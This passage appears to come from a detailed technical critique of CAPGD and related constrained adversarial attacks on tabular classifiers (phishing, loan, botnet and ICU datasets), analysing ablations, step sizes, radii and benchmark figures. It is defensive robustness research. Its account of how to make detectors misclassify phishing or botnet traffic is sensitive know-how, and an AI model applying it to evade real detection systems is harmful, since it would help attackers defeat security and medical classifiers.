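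A final repair would not usually fix row B. CAPGD has already repaired the equations in every row after the first update, so the remaining penalty normally comes from a rule that the repair does not handle, such as the limit on open accounts.

The starting point matters less when the attack returns the best point found. A run from the original row never returns a row with a lower penalised loss than the original, so if every update lowers that loss, the attack returns the original row unchanged. A run from a random start has no such guarantee and may return a row with a large penalty. But in a two-class task, a valid adversarial row always has a penalised loss above 0.69, so an invalid row can replace it only if its penalised loss is also above 0.69.

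### Testing every row for success

The attack could avoid this error by testing each new row and keeping the first that is valid, misclassified and within the radius. It would choose a row by penalised loss only if none passes. The tests would add little computation, because the attack already computes the model's output and the penalties for the penalised loss, and only the distance would remain to be checked. The attack could still use the row with the highest penalised loss to guide its search, even if it returns a different one.

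The printed algorithms do not do this. CAPGD ranks rows only by penalised loss, and CAA applies its success test only to the one row that CAPGD returns. CAA's published test compares entry $k$ with the $k$-th application, which makes sense only with one row per application. Its loop nevertheless runs over "Niter|X|" entries, the number of iterations times the number of applications, as if it examined every row of every run. The thesis corrects this limit to the number of applications.

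TabularBench's documentation does not make clear whether the released CAPGD tests rows during the run. CAPGD takes a set of constraints "to be checked successively" and a second model "used to compute the objective", which could mean that it does. However, MOEVA's entry has the same two descriptions even though its argument list contains no second model, so the wording may have been copied. The library also has a general class that runs several attacks and checks for success "at each step", but each step is a whole attack. The contributor guide recommends a separate tool, ObjectiveCalculator, for measuring success under constraints, and does not say when CAPGD calls it.

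If the released code tests only the final row, the published results for CAPGD may overstate the models' robustness, and nobody has reported by how much. The effect on CAA should be smaller because, in CAA, MOEVA attacks every application that CAPGD failed on. Saving all the rows from each run and applying CAA's three tests to them would show how many successes the selection rule discards.

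## How much the adaptive parts raise success rates

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD on 20 neural networks, five architectures trained on each of four datasets. CAPGD did much better than CPGD on 15 of them. On the other five, all trained on botnet traffic, neither attack lowered accuracy at all. In an ablation that removed one part of CAPGD at a time, the adaptive step accounted for only part of the improvement.

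### Datasets and models

| Dataset | Each row describes | Rows | Features | Relations | Class to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | a web address | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | phishing |
| LCLD | a loan | 1,220,092 | 47 | 10 | written off |
| CTU | network traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | botnet |
| WIDS | a patient in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30 | died |

The relations differ in kind as well as in number. Half of the URL relations are inequalities, such as the rule that a hostname cannot be longer than the whole address. The other half are if-then rules, such as the rule that an address containing "http" must also contain a slash. Most of the LCLD relations are equations, and all of the WIDS relations are linear. A successful attack on WIDS alters the record of a patient who died so that the model predicts survival.

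The five architectures come from a survey of deep learning for tables. TabTransformer applies attention to the categorical features, and TabNet uses it to choose which features to consider at each decision step. RLN learns a separate regularisation strength for each weight, which leaves a very sparse network. STG learns gates that switch features on or off. VIME first learns from unlabelled rows.

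CPGD and CAPGD both ran for ten iterations at an L2 radius of 0.5, with five random seeds. The same comparison includes LowProFool, a gradient attack that ignores relations between features.

### CAPGD against CPGD

Robust accuracy is in per cent, and the "no attack" column gives the accuracy on the unaltered rows.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD without the adaptive step | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
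| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 34.6 | 10.9 |
| | RLN | 94.4 | 92.8 | 30.2 | 12.6 |
| | VIME | 92.5 | 90.7 | 65.2 | 56.3 |
| | STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| | TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 34.4 | 19.3 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 44.4 | 27.1 |
| | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| | VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 59.7 | 55.5 |
| | TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
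| WIDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 48.0 |
| | RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 61.8 |
| | VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 62.9 | 51.4 |
| | STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| | TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 42.3 | 10.2 |
| CTU | all five | 95.1 to 97.8 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

On average, robust accuracy under CAPGD is 57.1 points lower than under CPGD on URL, 49.4 points lower on LCLD and 28.2 points lower on WIDS. The advertised improvement of 81 points is the largest single difference, for the TabTransformer model on URL. Averaged over all 20 models, including the five for CTU, the difference is 33.7 points.

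The workshop paper *Towards Adaptive Attacks on Constrained Tabular Machine Learning* describes the 81-point gain as an improvement over "the most effective constrained attack". This is misleading, because CPGD was only the best gradient attack that handled constraints. MOEVA was far more effective. It reduced robust accuracy on the same model to 18.2%, so CAPGD's lead over it was 7.3 points.

CAPGD closed most of the gap between gradient attacks and evolutionary search. It reduced robust accuracy further than MOEVA on 10 of the 20 models, did worse on 8, and tied on 2. CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds per model, while MOEVA took 48 to 165.

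The authors also counted the rows that each gradient attack turned into valid adversarial examples, pooling the five seeds and adding up the results for all the models. CAPGD succeeded on all 132 rows where CPGD did, all three where LowProFool did, and 6,597 where both failed. CPGD therefore succeeded on about 2% as many rows as CAPGD.

Pooling seeds favours CAPGD, because only CAPGD has a random start, but this advantage is small next to a ratio of 50 to 1.

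### The share of the step-size rule

Removing the adaptive step from CAPGD weakens the attack, raising average robust accuracy by 13.6 points on URL, 4.9 on LCLD and 16.0 on WIDS. These increases equal 24%, 10% and 57% of CAPGD's total lead over CPGD, so CAPGD keeps most of its lead on URL and LCLD without the adaptive step.

The adaptive step raised the success rate by 0.9 to 32.1 points on all 15 models where CAPGD had any success. On each of these models, the 95% confidence intervals with and without the adaptive step don't overlap, but they cover only the random draws in the attack. The variant without a random start has an interval of ±0.0 on every model, so the networks and the attacked rows must have stayed the same across seeds. A newly trained network of the same type might give a different result.

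The low average for LCLD is partly a floor effect. On the RLN model, CAPGD without the adaptive step already left only 1.1% of the loans correctly classified, so the adaptive step could remove at most 1.1 points. It removed 0.9, or about four fifths. The attack had more room to improve on TabNet, but the adaptive step lowered robust accuracy only from 7.3% to 6.3%. Most of LCLD's average comes from TabTransformer, where the difference was 17.3 points.

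These losses are much larger than Auto-PGD's gains on images, which were mostly below one point, but Auto-PGD faced a harder comparison. It was compared with the best of six fixed-step variants on each model, while the CAPGD ablation has a single alternative, whose steps the paper does not describe.

### Repair and starting points

The next table shows how many percentage points robust accuracy rises when one part of CAPGD is removed. A larger number means that the part mattered more.

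| Dataset | Model | Repair at each iteration | Original start | Random start | Adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 23.7 |
| | RLN | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 17.6 |
| | VIME | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| | STG | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| | TabNet | −0.1 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 15.1 |
| | Average | 0.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 13.6 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 11.2 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 17.3 |
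| | RLN | 5.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| | VIME | 15.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| | STG | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| | TabNet | 24.1 | 26.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| | Average | 11.9 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 0.2 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 16.9 |
| | RLN | 0.0 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| | VIME | 0.0 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 11.5 |
| | STG | 0.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| | TabNet | −0.1 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 32.1 |
| | Average | 0.0 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 16.0 |

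The adaptive step is the most important of the four parts on every URL and WIDS model. On LCLD, repair at each iteration matters on average more than twice as much as the adaptive step, and the original start also matters more than the adaptive step.

Repair makes a difference only on LCLD, where most of the relations are equations for a single feature. The repair operator skips the inequalities and if-then rules in URL. The paper does not list the 30 WIDS relations, but the ablation suggests that few or none of them are such equations.

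This part of the ablation probably measures the effect of repairing rows at every iteration rather than only at the end. Without repair at each iteration, CAPGD still reduced the RLN model's robust accuracy on LCLD from 68.3% to 5.3%. A gradient search alone would hardly ever satisfy LCLD's six single-feature equations exactly, so this variant very likely still repaired its final rows, a step with its own setting in TabularBench. If it did, the average loss of 11.9 points comes from letting the search violate the equations and correcting the rows only afterwards. An attack without any repair would presumably do much worse on LCLD.

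The two variants with a single starting point compute half as many gradients as full CAPGD, which may explain part of their lower success rates. A fairer test of the original starting point would replace it with a second random one.

Which start looks more useful depends on how the authors count. In the table above, losing the original start is worse on average for LCLD and WIDS, and the two are nearly equal for URL. The order reverses when the authors pool the successes from five seeds and compare each variant with full CAPGD:

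| Part removed | Share of the combined successes found by the variant | Share found by full CAPGD |
|---|---|---|
| Repair at each iteration | 93% | 99% |
| Original start | 98% | 99% |
| Random start | 87% | 100% |
| Adaptive step | 83% | 99% |

When runs are pooled, the variant without the original start has five random starts per row, which make up for most of what it lost. Pooling does not help the variant without the random start. For a single run of CAPGD, the original start is therefore more valuable than the random start on LCLD and WIDS, but with repeated runs the random starts matter more.

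More random starts also seem to provide some of the benefit of the adaptive step. In single runs, CAPGD without the adaptive step caused an accuracy drop 75% as large as full CAPGD did, averaged over the models. With five seeds pooled, it succeeded on about 84% as many rows. This comparison is rough because the two measures weight the datasets differently.

A share of 99% means that three of the variants each succeeded on some rows that full CAPGD missed, probably a few dozen out of nearly 7,000. The authors therefore slightly overstate the pooled results when they conclude that no part makes CAPGD worse at finding an adversarial example for a given row.

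### Why the losses do not add up

The losses in the ablation can add up to less or more than CAPGD's total lead over CPGD, so they can't be read as each part's share of that lead. For TabTransformer on URL, the four losses add up to 26.3 points, but the lead is 81.0. For the same architecture on LCLD, they add up to 50.3 points, which is more than the lead of 42.4.

Adding the drops in success rate from removing each part underestimates their combined effect when one part can make up for the loss of another. Suppose an attack can succeed on a loan from either of two starting points. If only one start is removed, the run from the other still succeeds, so the loan isn't counted in either drop.

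Assuming that CAPGD succeeds whenever either of its runs does, we can estimate from the published figures how often both starts work on the same loan. On TabNet for LCLD, full CAPGD succeeded on 61.1% of the sampled loans, compared with 56.6% using only the original start and 34.3% using only the random start. Both starts must therefore have worked on 56.6 + 34.3 − 61.1 = 29.8% of the loans, which is nearly half of CAPGD's successes. Another 26.8% needed the original start and 4.5% needed the random one. These two percentages are the losses in the ablation, so the losses don't include the loans that either start could reach.

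Adding up the losses from removing each part separately overstates their combined effect when some successes need both parts. Suppose the attack succeeds on ten of 100 loans only with both the adaptive step and repair at each iteration. Removing either part loses all ten successes, so the two losses add up to 20 points, although removing both parts would lower the success rate by only ten.

The ablation also removes parts from full CAPGD. Simonetto and colleagues did not test adding the same parts to CPGD one at a time, which could give very different numbers. For example, an adaptive step might help little when the attack cannot produce valid rows, but a great deal once repair has made them valid. The 24%, 10% and 57% above are therefore useful as a rough sense of scale, but they cannot be treated as each part's share of the improvement.

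### Other differences between the two attacks

The adaptive step leaves a large part of CAPGD's lead over CPGD unexplained. Without that step, CAPGD still beats CPGD by 43.5 points on URL, 44.5 on LCLD and 12.2 on WIDS. Several other differences between the attacks could account for this gap.

The second, random starting point explains little of CAPGD's lead over CPGD. Without it, CAPGD begins from the original row and computes ten gradients, as CPGD does, but still leads by 54.0, 44.9 and 24.3 points on the three datasets.

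A more likely cause is that CPGD can move a row only about 11% of the radius in ten iterations, if the gradient has length one. A row deep inside the correct class may need a change of 0.3 or 0.4 to be misclassified, and CPGD could not move it that far even if every step went in the best direction. The adaptive attack's lead would then come mostly from its longer steps, and an attack with long steps on a fixed schedule might achieve much of the same gain.

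However, a long reach does not guarantee success. With 20,000 steps, LowProFool succeeded on only three rows, perhaps because its altered rows broke the relations it ignores.

CPGD's results on LCLD suggest a problem with validity as well. CPGD lowered average accuracy by 2.0 points on URL and 1.0 on WIDS, but did not lower the accuracy of any of the five loan models. These models correctly classify only two thirds of the written-off loans, so many of their correct predictions are presumably close enough to the decision boundary for a short step to change them. Complete failure is easier to explain if CPGD's outputs violated the equations in LCLD. The paper's formula for CPGD includes a repair, but the authors describe CAPGD's repair operator as an improved version and do not specify which version CPGD used in this comparison. In 2021, CPGD found some valid adversarial loans, though with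 many more iterations and on a different network.

The unexplained 2023 result for CPGD is another reason for caution. It gives a robust accuracy of 21.7% on what appears to be the RLN model for URL. Against that figure, CAPGD's lead would shrink from 80.2 points to 9.1, and CPGD would beat the version of CAPGD without the adaptive step, which left robust accuracy at 30.2%.

The ablation leaves the role of the step-size rule itself open too, because the paper does not specify what replaces it. There are at least three possibilities:

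| Steps in the variant without the adaptive step | What the loss of 4.9 to 16.0 points would measure |
|---|---|
| 2ε throughout | the benefit of shortening the step at all |
| a shorter fixed step | the benefit of starting long and ending short |
| CPGD's preset decay | the benefit of much longer steps, chosen adaptively |

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the results. With CPGD's decay, the variant could barely move from either of its starting points, yet it reduced robust accuracy on the RLN model for LCLD to 1.1%. The model might misclassify some random starts by chance, but it would be surprising if it misclassified nearly all of them.

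The simplest way to implement the variant would be to skip the halving and leave the step at 2ε. TabularBench has a switch called `adaptive_eps` that may do this, but it is documented only as "whether to use adaptive epsilon". On images, a fixed step of 2ε did worse than shorter steps on most models. If the variant used 2ε throughout, the ablation compares the adaptive rule with a poor fixed step, and any sensible way of shortening the step might recover most of the drop in success rate. This is especially plausible with ten iterations, because CAPGD then halves its step after almost any setback, and its schedule is often close to a preset one. Halving the step at every checkpoint, regardless of the loss, would test whether the attack gains anything from basing the halvings on its progress.

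Simonetto and colleagues also do not say whether the variant keeps momentum. Momentum is a separate part of the update formula, so the variant probably keeps it, and the unexplained part of the lead then includes its contribution. If they removed momentum together with the adaptive step, the 13.6, 4.9 and 16.0 points are the combined effect of both. No variant removes momentum alone, so these results can't show whether it helps on tabular data. They write that all the components of CAPGD contribute to its effectiveness, but their evidence covers only the four that they removed.

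### Why CTU resists

On CTU, the five versions of CAPGD in the ablation gave identical results, so this dataset provides no evidence about the adaptive step. Valid adversarial rows do exist on CTU, since MOEVA reduced robust accuracy to 0.0% on TabNet and 40.8% on VIME with all the constraints enforced.

The authors suspected the constraints and sorted the 360 relations into four groups. The first two groups contain one equation each, which requires two sums to be equal. Both sums give the total number of packets sent in one equation and received in the other, and each equation involves 90 features. The third group has 34 rules that limit the average packet size to 1,500 bytes. The fourth has 324 rules that order the statistics for each port. For example, a minimum cannot exceed the corresponding maximum. The table gives robust accuracy under CAPGD when only some of these relations apply.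 Rows that include only part of the fourth group are averages over five random selections.

| Relations in force | Number | RLN | VIME | TabNet | TabTransformer | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 360 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Packets sent | 1 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Packets received | 1 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Bytes per packet | 34 | 75.3 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
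| Order of statistics | 324 | 97.2 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Half of these | 162 | 94.9 | 93.2 | 84.5 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| A quarter | 81 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 59.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| A tenth | about 32 | 85.2 | 11.3 | 43.0 | 95.1 | 95.3 |

A single equation is enough to stop CAPGD completely. The repair operator can't help because the left side of the equation is a sum, so CAPGD has to rely on the penalty, which is the absolute difference between the two sums. If all 90 features can change and count equally, a step of length η along the penalty's gradient changes that difference by √90 × η, or about 9.5η. CAPGD's shortest step under the printed formula, 0.03125, changes it by 0.30. The attack therefore keeps overshooting the exact solution, and the adaptive rule halves the step too few times to get close.

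MOEVA may avoid the problem by leaving all 90 features alone and altering others. CAPGD follows the gradient of every changeable feature at once, so its first step disturbs the sums. Rewriting the equation to isolate one feature might help, because the repair operator could then recalculate that feature after each update. This would work only if the attacker is allowed to change that feature and its new value stays within bounds. The authors did not try it.

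The equations also explain why removing one group at a time had no effect on CAPGD, since at least one of the two equations always remained. The most informative test would remove both equations and keep the other 358 rules, but the published results don't include it.

The number of ordering rules matters. On VIME, robust accuracy was 11.3% with a tenth of the rules and 93.2% with half. This could happen even if the rules' gradients never opposed each other. If a row had a 99% chance of satisfying each rule independently, it would satisfy 32 rules 72% of the time but all 324 only 4% of the time. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues blamed opposing gradients for CPGD's failure on CTU. Those may still play a part, but the results for single equations show that a gradient attack can fail without them.

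The kind of rule also matters. On the four models where CAPGD had any success, it did better under the 34 packet-size rules than under a tenth of the ordering rules, which is about the same number.

STG's robust accuracy stayed at 95.3% under every selection of constraints, and CAA, which adds MOEVA, did no better. TabTransformer was almost as resistant, with a lowest robust accuracy of 94.3% under both attacks. The models themselves are a more likely reason for this resistance than the constraints. For example, STG's gates may have switched off most of the features an attacker can change, so that no permitted change affects the prediction much. An attack with no relations enforced would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment always kept at least one.

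## Sensitivity to iterations, radius and fixed constants

Simonetto and colleagues describe CAPGD as an attack whose only free parameter is the number of iterations. This is accurate as to what the user has to set, since the radius is part of the attacker's task and every other number in the step-size rule is fixed. The paper provides little evidence on whether those fixed values suit tabular data. Its experiments vary the iterations and the radius only for CAA, the combination of CAPGD and MOEVA, and it reports no test of the constants that CAPGD took from Auto-PGD.

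### From five to 100 iterations

The experiment ran CAA with 5, 10, 20 and 100 iterations of CAPGD and kept MOEVA at 100 generations. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five models for each dataset.

| | 5 iterations | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, average | 29.5 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 26.2 |
| URL, TabNet | 13.8 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| LCLD, average | 13.4 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
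| WIDS, average | 48.5 | 45.2 | 43.1 | 42.3 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| CTU, average | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |

Going from 10 iterations to 20 lowered robust accuracy on 13 of the 20 models and raised it on none. Going from 20 to 100 lowered it on nine and raised it on four. Therefore, 20 iterations give most of the benefit. Since CAPGD is so much faster than MOEVA, a default of 20 would have added little runtime.

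The authors conclude that the number of CAPGD iterations has a limited impact. They report that the largest drop between 10 and 100 iterations is 3.5 points, for TabNet on WIDS. Their table gives 3.7 points for that model, and 3.5 for TabTransformer on the same dataset. Either drop is small in absolute terms, but on TabNet, 100 iterations succeeded on more than two thirds of the rows where 10 had failed.

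On TabNet for URL, robust accuracy rose from 9.3% to 10.5% between 20 and 100 iterations, which is more than the confidence intervals of ±0.3 can explain. This is less strange than it looks, because a run of 100 iterations is not a run of 20 that continues for longer. The checkpoints are fractions of the budget, so changing the budget also changes the steps. At a radius of 0.5, the printed formula and pseudo-code give:

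| Iterations | Updates that always use the full step | Halvings that can affect an update | Shortest possible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4 (40%) | 5 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 6 (30%) | 6 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 23 (23%) | 7 | 0.008 |

In a longer run, an invalid row also has more chances to outrank a valid adversarial one, so CAPGD can lose a success that a shorter run would have kept.

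### Why CAA is a poor gauge of CAPGD

A row counts as robust under CAA only if both CAPGD and MOEVA fail on it, so CAA's result stays the same if extra iterations let CAPGD succeed on a row that MOEVA would have broken anyway. The published results for each attack at the default settings give an idea of how much CAPGD could improve without changing CAA's result.

| Dataset and model | CAPGD alone, 10 iterations | MOEVA alone | CAA, 10 iterations | CAA, 100 iterations |
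|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, STG | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| WIDS, RLN | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

On STG for URL, CAA's robust accuracy is 58.0% at every budget from 5 to 100 iterations. Over that range, CAPGD alone could have lowered robust accuracy from 72.6% to nearly 58% without changing CAA's result. On TabTransformer for LCLD, CAPGD could have lowered it by up to 20 points while CAA lowered it by one.

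CAPGD's effect is easiest to see on WIDS, because it beat MOEVA on all five models there and MOEVA's successes masked less of it. Extra iterations also helped most on WIDS, but even with five iterations, CAA's average of 48.5% was 5.3 points below MOEVA's own. CAPGD therefore succeeded on rows that MOEVA missed, although it could not take a step shorter than half the radius. Some of CAPGD's successes evidently did not need very fine steps.

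The flat results on CTU are informative for only some models. On STG and TabTransformer, CAA's robust accuracy equals the accuracy without any attack, so CAPGD must have failed on every row, even with 100 iterations. Too few iterations, at least up to 100, therefore cannot explain its failure on those two models. On TabNet, MOEVA breaks every row by itself, so robust accuracy would be 0.0% whatever CAPGD did.

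A larger budget for MOEVA changed CAA's results much more. Increasing the number of generations from 100 to 200 cut robust accuracy on CTU from 94.0% to 24.1% for RLN and from 40.8% to 6.0% for VIME, and 1,000 generations brought both close to zero. The paper reports that longer searches reduced robust accuracy on only four of the 20 models, but its table shows drops of more than one point on 12 models between 100 and 1,000 generations. On TabTransformer for LCLD, robust accuracy rose instead, from 7.9% to 10.5%. The paper attributes this to MOEVA discarding valid adversarial rows while balancing its objectives. With a population ten times as large, MOEVA's success rate kept rising with the number of generations.

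The obvious remedy is to repeat the iteration test with CAPGD alone. Simonetto presents the budget tests again in the appendix of his thesis, but with the same figures and still only for CAA.

### The radius and the size of the steps

The radius affects both the rows that CAPGD may return and the steps it takes, since the first step is always twice the radius. CAA was tested at four radii, with ten CAPGD iterations each time.

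| | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Shortest possible step | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.31 |
| URL, average robust accuracy | 48.2 | 27.6 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| WIDS, average | 58.6 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 5.2 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| LCLD, average | 20.2 | 12.9 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| LCLD, STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
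| CTU, average | 68.4 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 62.0 |

Doubling the radius from 0.5 to 1 lowers the average robust accuracy for URL by 20 points, compared with 1.6 points for doubling the iterations. A tabular model's robust accuracy therefore means little unless the radius is reported with it.

Robust accuracy rose between radius 1 and radius 5 on four of the five LCLD models and on TabNet for WIDS. This is surprising because every row within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so a perfect attack would do at least as well with the larger radius. For at least 10.4% of the sampled LCLD loans, CAA found valid adversarial rows against STG at radius 1 but none at radius 5.

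One possible cause is the conflict between bounds and relations that Simonetto and colleagues expect at a large radius, though they do not tie it to a particular dataset. This conflict could easily arise in LCLD, where one feature is the loan amount divided by the borrower's annual income. If the upper bound on this ratio is 0.5, an attack that raises the loan to $30,000 and lowers the income to $20,000 may respect the bounds on both but violate the bound on the ratio, which is now 1.5. At a small radius, the loan and the income stay close to their original values, so the conflict rarely arises.

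Oversized steps could produce the same pattern. The thesis notes that when features are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible L2 distance is the square root of the number of features, which is 6.86 for LCLD. Example code in *TabularBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scales features this way. An attacker can change 28 of LCLD's features and so can move a row by at most 5.3, but CAPGD's first step at radius 5 is 10. Spread evenly over those 28 features, that step would change each by 1.9, nearly twice its range. Projection reduces the change to 0.94, which still moves almost every feature to or past one end of its range.

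The first four updates would then move the row from one extreme combination of values to another. Even after five halvings, the step is 0.31, which is longer than the smallest radius. CAPGD could hardly search as carefully near the original row as it did when it found adversarial examples at radius 0.25.

The pattern across datasets fits both explanations. If the listed features are the model's inputs, a radius of 5 is 73% of the largest possible distance for LCLD, about 63% for URL, 37% for WIDS and 18% for CTU. LCLD thus has the largest steps relative to that distance, as well as most of the equations. The increase on WIDS/TabNet is harder to explain by conflicting constraints, because the repair had no measurable effect on WIDS in the ablation. But CAA broke nearly every row on URL despite oversized steps.

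How CAPGD selects its output may also contribute. A model's confidence in the wrong class can keep growing as the row moves further away, so at radius 5 CAPGD may be more likely to select an invalid row over a valid adversarial one.

MOEVA's part in the increase is uncertain. Distance is one of the quantities it minimises, along with the constraint violations. If it uses the radius only to check its finished rows, a larger radius cannot make it fail more often, and the additional failures must come from CAPGD. If the radius also guides its search, both attacks may have become worse.

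Running each attack alone at radii 1 and 5 would show which of them got worse. For CAPGD, the next run should keep the radius at 5 but start with a step of 2, as at radius 1. If robust accuracy on STG then returned to about 38.5% or lower, the step size was the cause. If the paper's explanation is correct instead, many failed rows should violate a bound or an equation because the repair could not satisfy both, and counting the violated constraints would show this.

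Until someone does this, a tester evaluating a model at a large radius can also run the attack at several smaller radii and count any success. The combined result cannot be worse than the best single run.

Some changes are impossible at the default radius. On the scaled data, switching the loan term between 36 and 60 months covers a distance of 1, and another feature must also change to satisfy the instalment formula, which takes the total above 1. A valid attack at radius 0.25, 0.5 or 1 therefore cannot change the loan term. Of the tested radii, only 5 allows it, so raising the radius to 5 changes the search problem as well as enlarging the region.

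The thesis also reports an earlier test of CPGD's radius, on the 2021 network for LCLD. CPGD's success rate stopped improving at a radius of 0.1, while MOEVA's kept improving up to about 0.2. The gradient attack apparently could not use the larger radius. On CTU, both attacks' success rates changed little between radii of 0.5 and 8.

### Constants from image attacks

CAPGD applies Auto-PGD's constants, which Croce and Hein tested on images with at least 25 iterations, to tables with ten.

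| Constant | Value | Tests on tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum weight α | 0.75 | none |
| Share of updates that must raise the loss, ρ | 0.75 | none |
| First step | 2ε | only together with the radius |
| First checkpoint | 22% of the budget | only the effect of rounding at other budgets |
| Shortening of later periods | 3% of the budget each, down to 6% | only the effect of rounding at other budgets |
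| Factor at each reduction of the step | ½ | none |

The ablation removed the whole adaptive step, so it shows that some adaptation helped but not that the chosen constants are good. The iteration and radius tests do not isolate a constant either. Doubling the radius doubles both the first step and the permitted region, and the much larger effect of the region masks any effect of the step alone.

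These constants differ in how much they can affect the attack. The momentum weight enters every update except the first, and the initial step size applies to at least four of the ten updates. The threshold ρ can vary within wide ranges without changing the result of a ten-iteration run.

### Thresholds that give the same attack

With ten iterations, any threshold ρ above 2/3 and up to 1 leads to the same decisions, because the periods that matter contain only 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 updates. More generally, Condition 1, as Simonetto and colleagues print it in their June 2024 preprint, halves the step after a single failure among $n$ updates whenever

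$$\rho > \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If every update raised the loss, the condition leaves the step alone for any ρ up to 1.

The whole attack is therefore the same, not just each separate decision. Two runs with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.95 that start from the same row have the same updates up to the first checkpoint. Both thresholds give the same decision there, so the runs continue with the same step and reach the second checkpoint with the same rows, and so on to the end. Condition 2 does not contain ρ, so it cannot make the runs differ.

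Lower thresholds add only a few variants:

| Threshold ρ | Rises needed in the period of 3 | Rises needed in the period of 2 | Rises needed in a period of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2/3, up to 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| above 1/2, up to 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| above 1/3, up to 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| above 0, up to 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All positive thresholds up to 1 thus produce four different attacks. If a researcher varied ρ between 0.7 and 0.9 at ten iterations and found no effect, the result would give no evidence about whether 0.75 suits tabular data.

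The range shrinks as the budget grows:

| Iterations | Thresholds that act exactly like 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 0.5, up to 1 |
| 10 | above 0.667, up to 1 |
| 20 | above 0.667, up to 0.75 |
| 100 | above 0.737, up to 0.75 |

At 20 iterations, the first two periods contain five and four updates, and each can include one failure without triggering a halving. The iteration test therefore changed the strictness of the rule as well as the number and length of the steps. Some of the improvement between 10 and 20 iterations may come from this tolerance rather than the extra gradients. A 20-iteration run with ρ set to 1 would help separate these effects, because it would have the same budget but tolerate no failures.

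These ranges hold for the printed formula. If the released code rounds and compares as torchattacks does, the first period of a ten-iteration run has two updates, and every threshold from 0.5 up to but not including 1 gives the same attack.

The attack is much more sensitive to the first checkpoint fraction than to the threshold ρ. With a first fraction of 0.22, the fourth and fifth fractions are 0.70 and 0.80, so a ten-iteration run has checkpoints at exactly 7 and 8. With 0.225, they would be 0.72 and 0.825, which round up to checkpoints at 8 and 9. Losing the checkpoint at 7 would leave at most four useful halvings instead of five and double the shortest possible step to 0.0625. Even a tiny floating-point error could cause a value of exactly 7 to be rounded up to 8. At ten iterations, it would therefore be worth testing the first fraction, but not values of ρ between 0.7 and 0.9.

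### The same settings in TabularBench

*TabularBench*, the largest evaluation that uses CAPGD, uses the same settings as the 2024 paper: ten iterations, α and ρ of 0.75, the same checkpoint formula and an L2 radius of 0.5. It runs CAPGD only as part of CAA. For the undefended models, all five robust accuracies on URL and four of the five on WIDS match those in the 2024 paper to the decimal. For STG on WIDS, *TabularBench* reports 50.3%, while the 2024 paper reports 63.8%. This may be a copying error, since VIME also has 50.3%. *TabularBench* is also a chapter of Simonetto's thesis, so these figures are not an independent replication.

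The main addition in *TabularBench* is a set of defended models. Adversarial training fits a model on rows that an attack has altered, and data augmentation adds artificial rows to the training data. The benchmark repeats the budget tests on the most robust of these models for each architecture, using the same alternative values for the radius, CAPGD iterations and MOEVA generations. It does not vary α, ρ, the first step or the checkpoints in these tests.

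The models trained with both methods stayed robust on URL when either attack ran for more iterations. As before, MOEVA could hide an improvement in CAPGD. The radius again made a larger difference. At radius 5, TabNet's robust accuracy was above 40% with both methods and 0% with adversarial training alone.

The adversarially trained TabNet had looked excellent at the default radius, with a robust accuracy of 91.8%. Its results on unaltered data suggest that it scored well because it labels most addresses as phishing. It recognises 99.4% of phishing addresses, but only 62.6% of the addresses it flags are phishing. Since the test data are balanced, it must also flag about 59% of legitimate addresses. The attack only tries to make phishing look legitimate, so such a model is hard to defeat but not very useful.

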